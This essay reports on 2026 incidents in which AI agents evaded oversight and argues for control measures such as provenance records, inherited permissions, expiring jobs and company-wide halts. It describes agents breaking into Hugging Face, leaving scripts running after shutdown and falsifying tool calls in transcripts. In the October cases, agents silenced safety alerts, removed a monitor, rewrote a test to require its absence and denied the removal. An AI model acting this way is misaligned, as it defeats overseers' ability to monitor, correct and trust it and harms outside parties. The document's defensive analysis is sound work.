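The board also allowed one agent's action to have consequences days later, through other agents. On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face, because it had found a restricted dataset there. About a day later, another agent found working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The break-in followed on July 11. To foresee it from the original request, a monitor would have had to predict what hundreds of other agents would do with the answer.

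Some agents left background scripts running to report on the scorer to the board after their own shutdown. They knew that they would stop as soon as they submitted an answer and that scoring would begin only then. METR counted 351 messages connected with this technique. One agent noted that it would never see the result and called the step altruistic. Thornley's proposal aims to make agents indifferent to shutdown, but these agents weren't trying to avoid shutdown, so indifference wouldn't have given them a reason not to leave the scripts running.

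The board survived other interruptions too. When a sandbox reset itself, the agent inside lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR couldn't establish why. Activity fell sharply, but some of the remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages.

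On July 19, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to regain administrator access, which OpenAI had shut off two weeks before. A full record of the second group's actions would show them picking up the keys, but not how the keys got there.

### Who noticed

People saw parts of this early. Around May 26, an OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

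The store failed under the agents' traffic on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders still didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about unusual account activity on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face's report on July 20. The staff had several warnings but treated each as a limited problem, so people can make the same mistake as an automatic check that judges one action at a time.

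OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which covers the models' reasoning and sequences of actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after the incident, when it already knew the pattern. Even with an alert, staff would still have had to stop the run.

### Two monitors that agents weakened

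In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents left behind a change to the oversight itself. Zorz (2026) describes both in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent to turn employees' Slack feedback into evaluation tasks. The agent was not to post anything in Slack while it searched. When the safety monitor in its pipeline stalled, the agent concluded that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. Then the agent changed its mind and told the subagent to silence the alerts. The subagent deleted every recipient from the alert lists and set up the pipeline so that it could save a result only with the alerts turned off.

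The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent accurately told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but it didn't mention that the monitor was still running.

In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a system from a reference version without changing the existing tools. Another agent had told this agent never to disable the monitor. When this agent passed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction, asking only for monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both it and the subagent took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. The agent then reported that the work was done and, when the user asked directly, denied having removed the monitor.

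The changed test restricts what can happen later, as do the commitments that get around an impact penalty. An engineer who restored the monitor would have seen the code fail its tests and might have concluded that the monitor was the error.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first case to October 3 and the discovery of the second to October 6. OpenAI's systems didn't stop either run automatically, and OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately. The company has also seen several cases in which an agent that was still being monitored launched a new deployment with monitoring switched off.

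### Evasion, persistence and accident

These cases look alike from outside, since in each of them something escaped oversight. The reasons differ, and so do the remedies.

The file from May 8 was an accidental by-product of a failed attempt to do something else. The notes that followed were deliberate, but the agents wrote them to get missing files. OpenAI says the July agents' model was trained to be highly persistent, and much of what those agents did looks like persistence carried too far. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join the board.

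The agents intended to deceive the automatic scorer. On the first night they worked out how to calculate their flags without exploiting anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions.

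METR found no agent that gave tricking people as its reason for tampering with transcripts, but about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had falsified to show a different command from the one that ran. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but the technique would work equally well on a human reader or a run-time monitor. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts METR received.

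METR's conclusions about motive also depend on AI agents, which did most of the reading for its investigators. There were some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, too much for the investigators to read themselves. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR noticed that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that they had misled its investigators.

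Deliberate evasion of people is better documented in artificial tests. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that outside evaluators found an early version leaving hidden notes for future instances of itself, in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. The evaluators thought such attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice. The July agents left notes for each other far more effectively, but showed no sign of trying to undermine their developers in general.

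The October cases are harder to classify. OpenAI suggests that they may be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent removes anything that keeps it from finishing a task. That fits the stalled monitor but doesn't explain the false denial, which came after the work was done. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

The company plans to use paired evaluations to test whether its models specifically avoid monitoring. For example, one agent could encounter a stalled safety monitor and another a stalled spelling checker in the same pipeline. If agents disabled both equally often, they would seem not to understand why monitoring matters, but disabling the safety monitor more often would be evidence that they tend to escape monitoring.

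Similar behavior has occurred outside OpenAI. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described incidents in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

### Recording who started what

A better monitor for the first agent would help with some of these cases. The alternative is to track the work, whichever agent is doing it. This starts with a record that gives every job, process and agent an identifier and lists who or what started it. If the shop's agent starts a helper and the helper schedules a script, an overseer can use the record to trace the script back to the employee who made the request.

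OpenAI's package store had no such record because many of the agents used the same credential and so appeared as one user. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July.

METR's investigation gives some idea of what it takes to reconstruct a record afterwards. To match messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, METR's staff needed three visits, successive datasets from OpenAI and roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. They also had to estimate the times of individual actions, which the transcripts didn't include.

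A record of which process started which would still have missed the most important handover, because PHASEONE10841 didn't start its successor. The record also has to include which agents wrote and read each file in shared storage, so that an investigator could follow the dossier from one agent to the other.

The agents eventually built part of such a system themselves. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys so that others could check their signatures, and by the end of July 13 they had sent 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature proved only that the message came from the same agent as others signed with that key, not that anyone had authorized that agent to give orders.

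### Permissions that can only shrink

A helper should also inherit its limits. Write P for the set of things an agent may do and D for the set of checks that apply to it. When an agent starts a helper, the software can enforce

P(helper) ⊆ P(agent) and D(helper) ⊇ D(agent)

The helper then has no permissions that the agent lacks, and it is subject to every check that applies to the agent. If every launch follows this rule, the same limits apply to helpers launched by other helpers, however long the chain.

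Suppose the shop's agent may read the customer list and schedule mailings, but an employee must approve each mailing. If the agent starts a helper to translate the message, it can withhold the customer list from the helper, but it can't waive employee approval for any mailing the helper schedules.

The second October case broke the rule for D. The agent was told to keep the monitor on, but it passed this instruction to its subagent in weaker words. Software that attached the monitor to every new process wouldn't depend on how one agent phrases a request to another. Nayebi's proof relies on this kind of inheritance, and the October cases show that in practice somebody has to build it.

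The rule for P can also fail. When OpenAI replayed earlier misbehavior by its long-running model, new safeguards caught considerably more than before. In one of the actions they missed, the model started a second coding session inside its own, with a setting that removes the usual restrictions. The task didn't require that setting, and OpenAI rated the case as low severity.

Even perfect inheritance covers only the permissions an agent gets from its parent. The credentials the July agents used at Hugging Face came from the open internet. Agents can also combine their permissions. If one helper may read the customer list and another may send mail, a shared folder lets them email the whole list.

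OpenAI has said it is working to close the gap for workloads that agents launch. In October, it announced plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that monitoring is adequate) for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet this requirement.

### Expiry dates and approvals

A job with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. Expiry dates are the only measure that works on jobs missing from the record. Suppose every job the shop's agent starts expires after one hour, and only an employee can extend it. If the employees discover a problem at five o'clock and refuse all extensions, every job then running ends by six, including any that nobody has found.

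Hourly renewals create extra work. An employee with 40 useful jobs would have to make 320 renewals in an eight-hour day and would soon stop reading them. Letting the agent renew its own jobs would save this effort but defeat the purpose. A shop could let harmless jobs run for a month before renewal and mailings for an hour, but somebody would again have to judge in advance which jobs are harmless.

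Computer security ordinarily relies on passwords and access tokens that expire. On July 9, during the July incident, agents obtained access tokens for the package store that were valid for a year. Hugging Face, by contrast, revoked the stolen credentials, and some of the remaining agents noted that their access had ended. But the agents of July 19 had recovered a key for issuing new administrator tokens, so they could have replaced any that expired.

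Approval in advance matters most for irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, warns that the monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Stopping the agent at that point doesn't undo the action. The guide therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

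OpenAI has tested a partly automated version. In the Auto-Review mode of its coding agent, Codex, a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

The October cases are a harder test, and the result was worse. Zorz reports that OpenAI already required Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. But editing a list of alert recipients looks like routine maintenance, unlike breaking into another company's servers, which looks dangerous in any context. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring, which should help with further attempts of the same kind.

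### A halt that reaches everything

After the July incident, OpenAI had to remove each kind of thing the agents had left behind separately. In the first hours of July 20, its staff terminated six groups of running programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. The agents had also left files on another company's service. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on the model family involved was shut down, but on July 29 they found one more version still in use.

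To halt an agent and its descendants, operators need a record of which agent started which. They have to block new launches before they stop anything, because an agent may notice that its helper has stopped and start another. They can then stop each descendant.

In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to stop all evaluations of a given type of agent or task across the company. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. Ending an evaluation stops its agents, but a script that an agent has scheduled elsewhere keeps running without the model, so the operators have to find and stop it separately.

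For outside customers, what a halt stops depends on how their software sends requests to the model. OpenAI can block further steps if the requests are linked to the earlier conversation. Without this link, the system can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. The monitoring doesn't cover one older type of request. If an agent uses several types of request, a halt could therefore stop one part of it while another part keeps running.

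### Responsibility within a team

Records and halts work better if somebody in the group is responsible for using them. The July agents had rules among themselves that let one agent own a shared file and let others call for a hold or a veto before anyone changed it. In one case, a modified file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate checked what others had done in similar situations, announced a countdown, and restored the file only after nobody had objected. In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody answered.

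The agents' rules coordinated the work, and nobody was assigned to ask whether it should happen at all. METR found that agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the agents on the board when the attack began took part.

According to METR, one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could partly explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI plans to expand its training and tests of how agents interact, so that messages from unverified sources are less likely to mislead them.

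Designers could also give one agent in each team the job of raising objections. By itself, that probably wouldn't have been enough in October, when a subagent warned against silencing the alerts but then carried out the order to silence them. That agent would also have needed the power to refuse, or a way to contact a person without the other agents being able to block it.
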